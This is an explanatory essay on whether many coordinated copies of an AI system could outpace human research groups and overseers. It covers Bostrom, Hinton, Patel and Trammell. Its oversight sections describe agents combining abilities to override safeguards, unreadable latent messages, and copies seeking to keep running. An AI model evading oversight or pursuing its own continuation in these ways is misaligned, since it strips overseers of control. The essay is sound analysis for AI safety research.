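# Superintelligence as an organisational problem: could an AI system working across many laboratories outpace human coordination?

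## The claim, its parts and its terms

Superintelligence, often shortened to ASI, means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans, and human organisations, at nearly all cognitive work. No such system exists. Writers disagree over where its advantage would come from. Some expect it to think more deeply than any person can. Others expect the advantage to come from organisation, with many fast copies of one AI model using the results of many laboratories, sharing what each copy learns and acting together with few of the difficulties that slow people down. If they are right, human research groups and the people responsible for overseeing the system might be unable to keep up.

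The search for the cause of SARS, a new and often fatal respiratory disease, gives some idea of how well human laboratories can coordinate. The World Health Organization (WHO) issued a global alert on 12 March 2003. On 17 March it asked 11 laboratories in 9 countries, with different methods and equipment, to work on the problem together, as *SARS and Population Health Technology* recounts. They shared microscope pictures, genetic sequences and findings from patients' samples on a secure website and held daily teleconferences. The network identified the cause, a coronavirus never before seen in humans, thirty days after WHO's request. WHO's *Coronavirus never before seen in humans is the cause of SARS* (2003) credits the discovery to 13 laboratories in 10 countries, as the network had grown by then.

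Suppose that copies of one AI system had done the scientific thinking in all 13 laboratories, with people handling the samples. A copy is one running instance of a model. Copies share the same weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training, but each may have its own task. This arrangement would have saved some of the thirty days, because a copy in Rotterdam would not have had to wait for the next call to learn what a copy in Atlanta had found. *SARS, the First Pandemic of the 21st Century* (LeDuc and Barry, 2004) reports that laboratories in Hong Kong, Germany and the United States isolated the virus almost simultaneously. A system with a single plan could have given two of them other work, though three separate isolations have some value as a check.

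Other delays would remain. Koch's postulates, the traditional test of whether a microbe causes a disease, require scientists to find it in every case, grow it in pure culture, reproduce the disease with it in a susceptible host and then find it again in that host. The Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam completed the last two steps with monkeys, and the time monkeys take to fall ill does not depend on who reads the results. Before the network existed, three months also passed before WHO heard of the illness. *Progress in Global Surveillance and Response Capacity* attributes this delay to southern China's lack of field investigators, reference testing and open reporting. AI copies in the thirteen laboratories, however capable, would not have known about the illness during those months either.

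### Three forms of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post, summarises the chapter. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and its performance across many very general domains must far exceed that of any existing cognitive system, which rules out present companies and states. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

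The organisational argument rests mainly on how fast AI instances could run and how many there could be. It requires one system about as good as a competent researcher, which can then be copied and sped up, as software ordinarily is. It doesn't require a mind whose thoughts humans couldn't understand. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) imagine millions or billions of human-level instances, each sped up by orders of magnitude. They find it hard to deny that the whole would count as superintelligent, even if no single instance did.

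Speed and numbers are not interchangeable, though. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of searching for a fact on the internet. A person who worked at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. Adding people helps with parallelisable work, which a group can split, do at the same time and usefully recombine. It helps much less with work of great serial depth, meaning a long chain of steps each of which has to wait for the one before. Culturing a virus, infecting an animal with it and looking for it again is such a chain, and even faster thinking helps only between the steps.

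Greater speed or numbers would not obviously improve the quality of a system's thinking. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, gives the example of corporations, which can design every part of a smartphone but could never write an operating system in one minute. It also says that ten thousand average physicists probably would not have invented general relativity. So if the hard part of a research question is a single idea that no human-level researcher would have, the organisational argument gives little direct reason to expect copies to find it. It does give an indirect reason, because a fast or very large collective could do the research that leads to better minds, as Bostrom also argues.

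Genewein and colleagues set the threshold for artificial superintelligence (ASI) at a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. Under a definition like that, human groups cannot match a superintelligence by definition, because a system they could match would not qualify. It remains open whether organisation could enable human-level systems to reach that threshold, and whether systems well short of it could already outpace existing human groups and overseers.

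### The five links

The claim is easier to test in pieces. It has five links, and any of them could break.

1. Pooling: copies of an AI system make what one of them has learned available to all the others faster than people can.
2. Coordination: they spend less time and effort than people on dividing work, communicating and putting the results together.
3. Speed and numbers: they work faster than people, and there are far more of them.
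4. Falling behind: human groups, however well organised, cannot match what the copies achieve.
5. Loss of oversight: the people responsible for the system therefore cannot control it.

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argues that AI models could merge what they have learned, whereas people cannot copy knowledge between brains and so spend years or decades teaching one another. He also makes the bold forecast that there will be "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) starts from nearly the opposite observation, that more capable agents do not necessarily form a more capable collective. (An agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps with tools such as search or code.) What one agent privately observes has to become a reason for the whole group to act, and it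 can get lost on the way, even in a group of very clever copies.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, sums up the speed and number of such systems in a well-known phrase, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) explains the phrase as countless highly intelligent models that use computers with internet access, finish weeks-long tasks without supervision and work together.

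Even if pooling, coordination, speed and numbers all hold, human groups fall behind only on tasks where those advantages help, and the SARS monkeys are a reminder that they may not. The comparison also depends on which human groups are meant, because people can use AI too. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) describes arrangements in which one person directs many agents, or one AI serves many people, and predicts that any intelligence explosion will start from such mixtures. A laboratory with a thousand agents of its own would be a very different rival from a laboratory of 2003. It might keep up with the system and still face the problem of controlling its own agents.

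The loss of oversight is the link that most needs a separate argument, because it does not follow from the others. An overseer may need only to stop a system, which is usually much easier than matching it. A safety inspector can close a chemical plant without being able to design one. Stopping is easier in principle with AI systems because, as Genewein and colleagues point out, a computer program can be halted for any length of time. If people keep control of the power supply and know when to cut it, they could in theory supervise a system that outperforms them at everything else.

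The objection is that stopping a system helps only if it happens in time and the harm can be undone. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks (returning a system to an earlier state) may not be effective against agents that act at superhuman speed and scale, and may be useless once an agent has done something irreversible. People therefore don't need to match the system's intelligence, but they do need to recognise trouble before the damage is done. Oversight can also fail without any superior intelligence being involved. At the start of the SARS outbreak, three months passed before the responsible body learned that there was anything to investigate.

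### What "across many laboratories" can mean

Writers use the phrase, or something like it, for arrangements that need quite different kinds of access.

One arrangement is a shared model, a single AI model that serves many laboratories and learns from all of them. Every laboratory must agree to let the model train on its data, and somebody must send the improved model back. Ten pharmaceutical companies tried a narrow version in a project called MELLODDY. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* describes how the platform combined the companies' gradients, the corrections that training makes to a model's weights, into one global model without revealing any company's confidential data to the others. Commercial versions now exist. Eli Lilly lets other companies use some of its machine-learning tools and in return trains the models on their data, according to *Pharma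 Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*.

All ten MELLODDY partners got slightly better predictions. The review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts the gains at 4% and 2% on a score of progress towards perfect prediction, from a pool of more than 2.6 billion measurements. Sharing the lessons had not removed the differences in how each company ran its tests and labelled its results. MELLODDY's models only predicted the activity of compounds, so the size of the gain is a poor guide to what a general system would gain from the same access. The access is more instructive, because ten competitors had to consent to it.

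A single-developer fleet needs far less consent. One company runs many copies on computers it controls, and it can let them exchange messages, use a common memory or share changes to their weights without asking anyone else. Beyond the published literature, the fleet has access only to the developer's own work and whatever customers or partners agree to share. Amodei's datacenter is closest to this arrangement, which is probably the one outsiders can observe least.

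Finally, in a mixed network, systems from different developers interact with one another. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "patchwork" for a possible outcome in which general ability arises from many agents that each lack it. In its example of a financial report, one agent finds the company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trends, and a coordinating agent that could not have done all of this writes the report. The network may also include people hired for narrow jobs. It needs common protocols for finding and addressing other agents, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, and each owner's permission to use tools and data. Because the developers do not share their weights, knowledge travels in messages and files. Patel's argument about pooling knowledge by merging weights therefore applies to shared models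 and fleets, but not to mixed networks.

The arrangements differ just as much in who could intervene. A fleet's owner can shut it down, but nobody owns a mixed network, and Tomašev and colleagues think that central oversight of one may not be possible. They add that general ability could emerge in such a network without anyone recognising it at first. It may also be unclear whether there is a single agent to stop. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) examines when a group of agents counts as a single agent with aims of its own. The paper's practical motivation is that agents might combine individually harmless abilities to override safeguards and carry out a cyberattack. An overseer who checked each agent separately would miss this risk.

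### The four parts of oversight

Oversight is people's ability to notice what an AI system does, to understand it, to decide about it, and to stop or correct the system in time. A remedy for one of these may do nothing for the others. A complete log of every message helps people notice what the system does, but they still don't understand it if no reader can tell whether a proposed experiment is sound or dangerous. If they do understand it, a committee that meets once a month will still decide too late. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* focuses most on the decision stage. It says that by default there will be no time for extended deliberation and slow trial and error, and that institutions that now move slowly need to be improved beforehand.

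An AI system could do a great deal of work before people manage to stop it. If *N* copies each work at *s* times human speed, and people take time *L* to notice a problem, decide what to do and halt the system, the copies do *N* × *s* × *L* hours of work, measured at human pace, before they stop. With 1,000 copies at ten times human speed and a delay of one hour, that is 10,000 hours, or about five working years for one person. The overseers in this example don't have to match the system's output, but they do have to act quickly or ensure beforehand that five years of unsupervised work could do no lasting harm. The formula doesn't measure the possible harm, which depends on what the copies are able to access.

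One response is to ask people for fewer decisions. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) proposes that people keep authority over collective purposes and constraints, while agents pursue their tasks within those boundaries without needing approval at every step. This would leave people with much less to decide, but they would still have to set the boundaries in the right place and notice when an agent crosses one.

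### What evidence can reach

Since no superintelligence exists to examine, every claim in the debate is an inference from something else. Genewein and colleagues describe two ways to reason about it. One extrapolates from today's systems and trends, and risks missing ways in which ASI would differ. The other sets an upper bound, using a mathematical account of an ideal agent that no system could surpass. Physics also sets upper limits: signals travel no faster than light, and experiments that nobody can simulate well have to be run in real time. These limits would bind any system, but Genewein and colleagues concede that they rarely settle whether ASI could do some particular thing, such as "cure" ageing, and most of the interesting questions are about what lies between today's systems and those limits.

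Experiments can establish causes because researchers can hold the AI model fixed, change who may talk to whom, and measure how the group's answers change. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* uses this method to try to find out which changes to a group's rules repair which kinds of failure. The results cover only the models and tasks tested, and a better model may not have the same weakness. Findings about human teams may also not apply to copies of an AI model. If a team slowed down because the task had to be done step by step, copies would slow down too, but they might not if the cause was tiredness or jealousy among the team's members.

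Field observation, meaning records of real work by people or AI systems, captures the scale and mess that experiments leave out. It usually lacks a comparison group, so it is hard to say what caused what, and often the organisation that ran the work also kept the records. One good case report is enough to refute a claim that something never happens, but it cannot show how often it happens, because people write up the striking cases. The SARS network is a striking case: WHO itself spoke of record time, and the network's coordinator said that the participants had put aside profit and prestige. Its thirty days are therefore a fair standard for asking whether any human group could keep pace with a superintelligence, but much too generous for estimating how most groups would do.

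## Arguments from theory: how copies of one system could pool knowledge and act together

The main arguments that copies of an AI system could work together better than people do predate today's AI models. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, wrote about emulations, which are software models of particular human brains. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, covered both emulations and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do roughly what a human mind does without necessarily resembling a brain. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists ten advantages of digital minds, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints. Shulman, Sotala and Bostrom all argued from the fact that people can copy ordinary software, edit it and run it on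 faster machines.

### Copying skill

Every new scientist has to start training from nothing. Sotala points out that a child typically needs two or even three decades before it can do productive work, and that raising one to the age of 18 in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000. Copying a digital mind would require only more hardware, so a laboratory with one excellent AI crystallographer could have a thousand the same day if it had enough computers.

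That condition can be restrictive. Sotala estimated how many copies of a digital mind could run if it hacked into as many personal computers as the most successful malware of his day had infected. He assumed that each computer would be a hundred times more powerful than those of 2012 and that each copy would need 10 trillion operations a second. He arrived at 12,000 copies, comparable to the staff of a very large research institute but far fewer than the population of a civilisation.

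Present AI models have this advantage, since developers already run many copies of each. But copying only multiplies a skill that already exists. A thousand copies of the crystallographer know what one of them knows, and share its gaps and many of its mistakes. In March 2003 nobody had seen the SARS virus, so a thousand copies of the world's best virologist would have started out knowing as little about it as the original.

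Sotala also thought that one digital mind might master a skill, package it as a self-contained module and pass it to the rest. Developers can do something like this today by training a small add-on set of weights that any copy of the same model can load. It is less clear how far this method extends, because the weights that store one skill in a large model usually help to store many others. Sotala said that this advantage and most of the others depend on digital minds being easy to understand and modify.

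### Sharing what each copy learns

Bostrom imagined a billion copies of one program synchronising their databases at intervals, so that every copy would know whatever any of them had learned in the past hour. He added that the copies would need a standard format for their memories, so the method would not work between just any two machine minds or among the earliest emulations.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks (models made of simple units joined by weighted connections), has described a mechanism that does provide such a format. A developer runs the same model on many pieces of hardware and gives each copy different data. Each copy works out its own changes to the weights, as each company's did in MELLODDY, and the developer averages these changes and applies the result to every copy. The copies stay identical, and each gains something from data it never saw. Hinton (2023) argues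 in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. Brains can't share knowledge this way because each brain's connections suit only its own neurons, so a pupil has to learn by imitating what the teacher says and does.

Hinton said in a podcast interview, The Diary Of CEO's *Godfather of AI* (2025), that a sentence holds perhaps 100 bits and people are lucky to pass on 10 bits a second, while copies of a model pass on trillions. He concluded that the copies are billions of times better at sharing information. He put it at millions of times in the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, so both figures are best read as illustrations. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) independently supports the human rate, putting a person's information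 throughput at about 10 bits a second, even though the senses take in at least a billion.

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, contains 8 trillion bits. A link that carries 100 billion bits a second would transmit it in 80 seconds. A person who passed on 10 bits a second would need about 25,000 years to convey the same amount, and someone four times as fast would need more than 6,000.

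The comparison is lopsided, however, because it sets copying a whole mind against speech, which nobody uses to transmit a whole mind. Suppose a scientist in Rotterdam tells one in Atlanta that the infected monkeys have fallen ill. At Hinton's rates the sentence takes ten seconds, and it is enough because the listener is already a virologist and can work out what follows. Two copies that synchronise a trillion weights send a trillion numbers whether they have learned a great deal or one fact, so the amount of data sent is a poor measure of learning.

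Averaging also weakens lessons that few copies learn. In the interview Hinton gives the example of a connection whose strength rises from 2.4 to 2.5 as a copy learns. If only one of two copies makes this change, the average is 2.45, and if only one of a thousand does, it is 2.4001. A developer can repeat the lesson, or add the changes together instead of averaging them, at greater risk of disturbing what the other copies know. Averaging therefore suits patterns that many copies encounter, as when they train on different parts of the internet. It is less well suited to a discovery that one copy makes in one laboratory, which is what a research organisation most needs to spread.

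For averaging to work, corresponding units must also keep doing the same job in every copy. Consider two tiny networks, each with two inputs, *x* and *y*, and two internal units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In network A, unit 1 receives *x*, unit 2 receives *y*, and the network's output is three times unit 1's output, plus unit 2's. Network B swaps the two units, so it computes the same function. For *x* = 1 and *y* = −1, both networks give 3. If somebody averages their weights, each unit receives half of *x* plus half of *y*, which is zero, and the merged network gives 0.

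Copies that start from identical weights and have not drifted far apart are unlikely to have swapped roles in this way, so merging them is much safer. Hinton's argument is therefore strongest for copies that a single developer runs and synchronises constantly.

### Communicating quickly

Copies can also send each other messages. Sotala attributes much human misunderstanding to the same word calling up somewhat different concepts in different people. Copies have almost the same concepts, so a word should mean almost the same thing to each of them. He adds that digital minds could send far more at once, or even exchange parts of their concepts directly. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel similarly expects AI models to exchange latent representations, the numbers that a model's layers pass to one another before the model produces words.

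A footnote in the same essay gives a reason against this. A sender who has to express a thought in a limited number of symbols must decide what matters, which may help the group work better. Human overseers also couldn't read messages in internal numbers unless someone found a reliable way to translate them.

Shared concepts don't guarantee shared context either. If one copy has spent a week on a failing test and writes to another that "the control looks wrong again", the other copy understands every word but doesn't know which control is meant or what was wrong with it before. People in the same trade often have the same trouble. The sender can attach the whole week's record, which a copy will read much faster than a person would, but every recipient then has to read it. Being copies should prevent most misunderstandings about what words mean, but far fewer of those that arise because one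 copy has seen something the other hasn't.

### A firm made of copies

In his essay, Patel imagines a company with all these advantages, in which every worker and manager is an AI. He developed the idea with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He says he is 25% sure that it roughly describes how such firms will work, a figure that people tend to omit when they cite the essay as a forecast.

The firm in the essay is a version of Google run by an AI counterpart of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. It copies whole teams that have worked well together and replaces 30,000 middle managers with copies of the AI Pichai, who can then review every piece of code and answer every customer. A central "mega-Sundar" sends out specialised copies and merges what they learn back into itself. Adding an expert takes only computing time, so the firm can scale up whatever ability it lacks. It might spend 100 billion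 dollars a year on computation for its top decisions alone. It gets cheap specialists by distillation, which means training smaller models on the large model's behaviour.

Finally, such firms would evolve. Patel cites the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why excellent companies do not clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answers that companies consist of people, whom nobody can copy. An AI firm could copy itself with its culture and know-how intact, and competition would then select among the variants, much as natural selection does among organisms.

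Patel himself raises two difficulties. The first is that planning inside a firm needs an outside measure of success, which profit and loss now provide, and a firm that grows too large may drift away from what its customers want. The second is the principal-agent problem, in which employees pursue aims other than their employer's. He thinks this problem would disappear inside the firm but become worse between the AI executives, who would know everything about the company, and the human shareholders, who would know roughly nothing. This bears directly on oversight, because the shareholders, as owners, could presumably dismiss the management but would have little idea when to do so.

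Copying and scaling would work with models that never learn after release, and developers already use distillation. Merging is where the essay departs furthest from present systems, because the central model can only reabsorb the copies' experience if they have learned from it.

### Learning on the job in late 2026

Patel accepts this. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he says that a predefined set of skills is not enough to automate even a single job, because each day includes a hundred tasks that require judgement and knowledge learned at work. He expects that within a decade or two AI will learn as people do, with billions of instances that "copy and merge all their learnings".

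Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of Safe Superintelligence and formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, made a similar case in an interview with Patel in November 2025. According to a summary in the newsletter Artificial Intelligence Monaco, he argued that superintelligence would come partly from merging one model's experience in thousands of different jobs across millions of instances. This is probably the most important version of the pooling argument, because it doesn't require any instance to be a genius. A model that learned on the job could train as a surgeon, a chemist and a patent lawyer in the same year and combine the lessons, which no person could do. The Decoder (2025) reports that Sutskever thinks fundamental research is needed before models learn as efficiently as people. He later clarified that larger models would keep improving but "something important" would still be missing.

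Most models in use cannot learn in this way because their weights stay frozen while they work. A report by the software company Workday quotes Hinton as saying that they lack "fast weights", connections that change during use. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), calls large language models a "dead end" for superintelligence and argues that agents must keep learning from experience after release, according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper.

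One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that trains on something new loses what it knew before. On Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls the problem "totally curable" with a training method he and his colleagues developed. He and Javed have founded a company to build such agents, so they have an interest in the claim being true. If they are right, the main technical barrier to merged learning could disappear suddenly, but a cure for forgetting in one model would not by itself show how to combine what a million copies have learned.

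Developers have two substitutes in the meantime. Copies can write notes in a shared memory that other copies search and read. This is quick and also works between different models, but the knowledge still has to be written down, and a copy that doesn't find the right note learns nothing. The developer can also train the next version of the model on records of the copies' work. All the copies then get the lessons in their weights, but only when the developer releases a new version, rather than within the hour Bostrom imagined.

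Both substitutes need the customers' consent, as MELLODDY's pooling did. A drug company that uses a model under contract may forbid the developer to train on its records or share its notes with a competitor's copy. A model might work in a thousand laboratories but have permission to pool what it learned from very few of them. Pooling may therefore happen first in a developer's own research.

### Whether copies share goals

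Bostrom's "copy clan" is a group of identical or nearly identical programs that share a goal. He says such a group would avoid the inefficiency that arises in any large human group because its members lack a uniform purpose. Sotala explains the human problem using the work of the economist Mancur Olson. When everyone benefits from a result whether or not they helped produce it, each member of a large group has a reason to leave the effort to others. Copies might have no self-interest, since losing one would hardly threaten their purpose. They would then save the resources people spend on preventing free-riding and betrayal.

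Bostrom includes a common goal in his definition, but identical weights do not guarantee one. If one copy of a present-day model has instructions to bargain for a buyer and another for the seller, they will work against each other, and their developer would consider this correct behaviour. Much of what a copy pursues depends on its task and context, which differ between copies by design.

Some goals also cause conflict when every copy shares them. If each copy aims to keep itself running, for example, the copies compete for the same computers. Shulman discusses a person who cares only about her own future selves. If she makes two copies and cares equally about both, he argues, she will want to alter them so that they care equally about each other. This change would be unnecessary if copies already cared about each other in this way.

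Copies with the same unselfish goal can still disagree about how to reach it. Two copies trying to find the cause of an epidemic may have evidence for different viruses and need the same electron microscope. Quick communication would settle many such disputes, because neither copy has a career to protect. It would not settle all of them, and in a large 2026 run some agents refused to join what the rest of the group was doing.

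Shulman expected the copies' values to drift apart with experience. To counter this, he proposed saving an emulation when its motives are known, testing copies of it exhaustively, and letting each copy work for a limited time before deleting it and starting a fresh one. The members of what he calls a superorganism would accept deletion for the sake of the group. He pointed out that this would also raise output, because every copy could start rested and at its best. Fresh starts are routine with today's AI models, since each new conversation begins from the same weights.

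Deleting a copy also deletes what it has learned, which Hinton's and Patel's arguments need it to keep. Shulman's argument, however, depends on wiping copies before what they learn changes them. A developer could have each copy write down its results before deletion, but then knowledge passes through notes again, and the notes may influence the next copy's aims as well as its beliefs. If the developer merges weights instead, a change in one copy's aims can spread along with its knowledge. A system that both learns quickly from many places and keeps one fixed purpose may be possible, but none of the three lists shows how to build one.

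Copies that share stable goals could be easier to oversee in one respect. A thorough test of one saved state is informative about every copy that starts from it, whereas an employer has to judge each new employee separately. Shulman suggested that rival powers could enforce a treaty with joint teams of trusted copies. These copies would send only short public messages, to prevent coded communication, and would regularly be reset to their saved states. All of this depends on a good test, because any dangerous motive it misses would be present in every copy.

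### Thinking faster

Bostrom notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, which is ten million times faster. This ratio is not a measure of how much faster a digital mind would think, because a single thought may take an enormous number of processor cycles, and the brain makes up for slow parts by using billions of them at once. Sotala shows that a much smaller advantage would matter, since a mind that ran only 10% faster than a human would gain more than a month every year.

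*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, is the best-known attempt to estimate how greater speed would affect research. They imagine three AI companies with the same total computing but very different staff.

| Company | Researchers and engineers | Quality | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 800 | nobody above today's median | one week |
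| NormalCorp | 4,000 | as in a leading AI company | one year |
| AutomatedCorp | 200,000 AI copies | all world-class | 50 years, done in one |

Most people feel that SlowCorp would achieve very little. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp could match its progress in a tenth of the time or less. AutomatedCorp is ahead of NormalCorp by about as much as NormalCorp is ahead of SlowCorp, so it should progress at least ten times faster than NormalCorp, and their best guess is about 20 times. Anyone who expects only a small gain from automation should either expect SlowCorp to do nearly as well as NormalCorp or explain why the gap between NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp would matter less.

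Their estimate is fairly cautious. AutomatedCorp has 50 times the staff working for 50 times as long, or 2,500 times the labour, but they expect only 20 times the progress. Because it gets harder to use more people at once, they treat the fiftyfold increase in staff as worth about as much as the fivefold increase from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, roughly a factor of three. A factor of three in the AIs' speed also comes simply from working day and night. However, they make a large assumption in treating the copies' ideas as being as varied as those of a human research group.

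The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that the two steps are symmetrical. Greenblatt and Lifland give the example of a wheat farmer, whose harvest would fail with a hundredth of the water but hardly improve with a hundred times as much. Similarly, today's research methods suit today's balance between staff and computers, so SlowCorp suffers from having too few people to use its machines well, but AutomatedCorp gets no matching benefit from having too many. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this matters much, because AI researchers have already coped with a more than ten-million-fold increase in computing over 12 years. A reader commenting on the LessWrong posting of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) replies that progress may be limited by the number of experiments close to the largest size of the day, and that this number did not grow in that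 time. If the reader is right, AutomatedCorp's researchers would spend much of their 50 years waiting for results.

The thought experiment is also about AI research, where nearly all experiments run on the company's own computers. Other sciences would probably gain less from the same speed, because their experiments often depend on processes that faster thinking can't shorten, as with the SARS monkeys. If a monkey takes three weeks to fall ill, a copy that thinks 50 times faster than a person has nearly three years' worth of thinking time before the result arrives.

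## Arguments from theory: what limits any large group, human or machine

Waiting for results is only one limit on a large group. Some other limits follow from counting alone, without evidence about people or AI models.

### Communication paths

A group of *n* members contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and any pair may need to exchange information. Ten members form 45 pairs and 1,200 members form 719,400, so a group 120 times as large has nearly 16,000 times as many pairs. If every pair had to stay in touch, the members of a large enough group would have no time for other work.

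One way to reduce the number of links is to send everything through one member, the hub. A group of 1,200 then needs only 1,199 links. But if each of the others sends one report an hour and a report takes a minute to read, the hub receives about twenty hours of reading every hour. A hierarchy spreads this load by having each coordinator read the reports of perhaps ten members and pass on a summary. But a finding then goes through several summaries before it reaches distant parts of the organisation, and any of them may leave out an important detail.

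A shared board, which everyone can write on and read, needs no hub and only 1,200 links, but it doesn't reduce the reading. If each member posts one 200-word message an hour, everyone has about 240,000 words to read every hour, roughly the length of three novels. People couldn't read that much. Copies of an AI model could, but the developer would pay for the same reading 1,200 times, and each copy would still have to work out which messages mattered. Members can search the board instead, but they may miss things they didn't think to search for.

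A shared board may also make a group agree too early. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) draws on studies of networked communities in which tightly connected groups with uniform methods amplify the first evidence they get and settle on an inferior idea. In its example, peptic ulcers, early studies favoured stomach acid as the cause, and an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria. Research on bacteria nearly stopped, but a few dissenters continued and eventually showed that bacteria were responsible. If all the researchers had read the same board and changed their minds together, there might have been no dissenters left. Rapid pooling could therefore do harm when early evidence is misleading, and Singer and Garzino Demo favour semi-independent clusters.

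### Work that has to be done in order

Suppose communication cost nothing. A large group would still run into a limit that the computer architect Gene Amdahl described in 1967 for parallel processors, and which the blog just a tourist, in *The 20x Ceiling*, applies to work with AI. If a group can split a fraction *p* of a job evenly among *N* workers, but has to do the rest in order, it finishes faster than one worker by a factor of

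S = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*).

Suppose a job would take one worker 10,000 hours, with *p* = 0.95. The group can share 9,500 of those hours, but the other 500 are steps that must be done in sequence. Ten workers finish in 500 + 950 = 1,450 hours, which is 6.9 times faster than one worker. A thousand workers need 509.5 hours, which is 19.6 times faster. The speed-up can't exceed 20 times, however many workers there are, because the 500 hours always remain.

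Coordination makes this worse. If each member adds one hour to the schedule for briefing and for fitting the parts together, ten workers now take 1,460 hours, a hundred take 695, and a thousand take 1,509.5, which is longer than the ten. The one-hour figure is invented, but if coordination time keeps growing with the size of the group, additional members eventually slow the work down.

Economists have a counterpart to Amdahl's law. Jones and Tonetti use the term "weak links" for tasks that other tasks can't easily replace. In their model, rapidly improving machines take over most tasks, but the tasks left to slowly improving people still limit output, so automation speeds up economic growth remarkably slowly.

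Amdahl's formula treats *p*, the share of a job that can be split, as fixed, but in research it often isn't. If a new method lets a group split 99% of the job instead of 95%, the greatest possible speed-up rises from 20 times to 100 times. In a group of a thousand, such a method would speed up the work far more than adding another thousand members.

### Trammell's model

Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, includes such methods in a model of technological progress. His *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) summarises a longer paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*. He begins by contrasting goods with ideas. A company that doubles its factories, workers and materials can make at least twice as many cars by repeating what it already does. If two research teams do the same work, however,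 the world still gets only one discovery. More researchers therefore help only as far as the research is parallelisable, meaning that it can be split into different tasks done at the same time.

Trammell imagines a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, install and test improvements, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would help by letting them test many changes at once. He calls such tools "parallelization technology", which covers whatever a field needs to divide, carry out, coordinate and integrate its work. Software for running teams of AI agents is another example.

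In the model, progress is limited by whichever is scarcer, the raw research inputs (researchers, computers and so on) or the parallelization technology needed to use them together. For example, if a field's tools can keep 1,000 researchers usefully busy, a field with 400 can speed up progress by hiring more, but one with 5,000 gains nothing from hiring until its tools improve. Trammell thinks most fields have historically been short of researchers, so economists could leave parallelization technology out of their models without much harm. Automation could make it the main limit by increasing the number of researchers very quickly.

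The result matters most for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI, the improved systems do the next round of research faster, and progress keeps accelerating. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as quickly as effective research inputs, it never holds research back, and the conventional models are right about whether an explosion happens.
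- If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

Trammell argues that no developer could have enough chips to run every possible AI experiment at once and keep the best result. A model with 10 trillion weights, even if each were only a 0 or a 1, could take 2 to the power of 10 trillion different forms. With today's storage, a device that held them all would be so large that light would need vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Researchers therefore have to choose which experiments to run, and they usually learn how to choose from earlier ones.

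This leads to his first bottleneck, serial depth. Some of the computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a developer run more experiments at once, but only technological advances such as faster chips shorten each experiment. The second bottleneck is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid duplicating plans, learn from each other's results, spread out over the promising directions and combine what they find. At any moment there is a limit to how many can do this, and raising that limit is itself a research problem.

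Trammell concedes that AI copies, which don't need years of education before they join a project, may be much easier to coordinate than people. He therefore expects that moving from human to machine research could bring a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can work together. That number would still have a limit, though, and a fast-growing population of AI researchers might reach it.

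An intelligence explosion depends on whether a ceiling exists, but the one-time jump may be enough for AI systems to outpace human groups. If people can usefully combine 1,000 researchers on a problem and AI systems can combine 100,000 copies, the human group could fall far behind in any of the three cases.

### How to measure the ceiling

Hardly anyone has measured how parallelisable AI research is. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger populations of AI agents the same well-defined problem and recording how much progress each makes in a fixed period. He suggests the problem of training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. People already compete in a public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, to train the model to a set standard in the least time.

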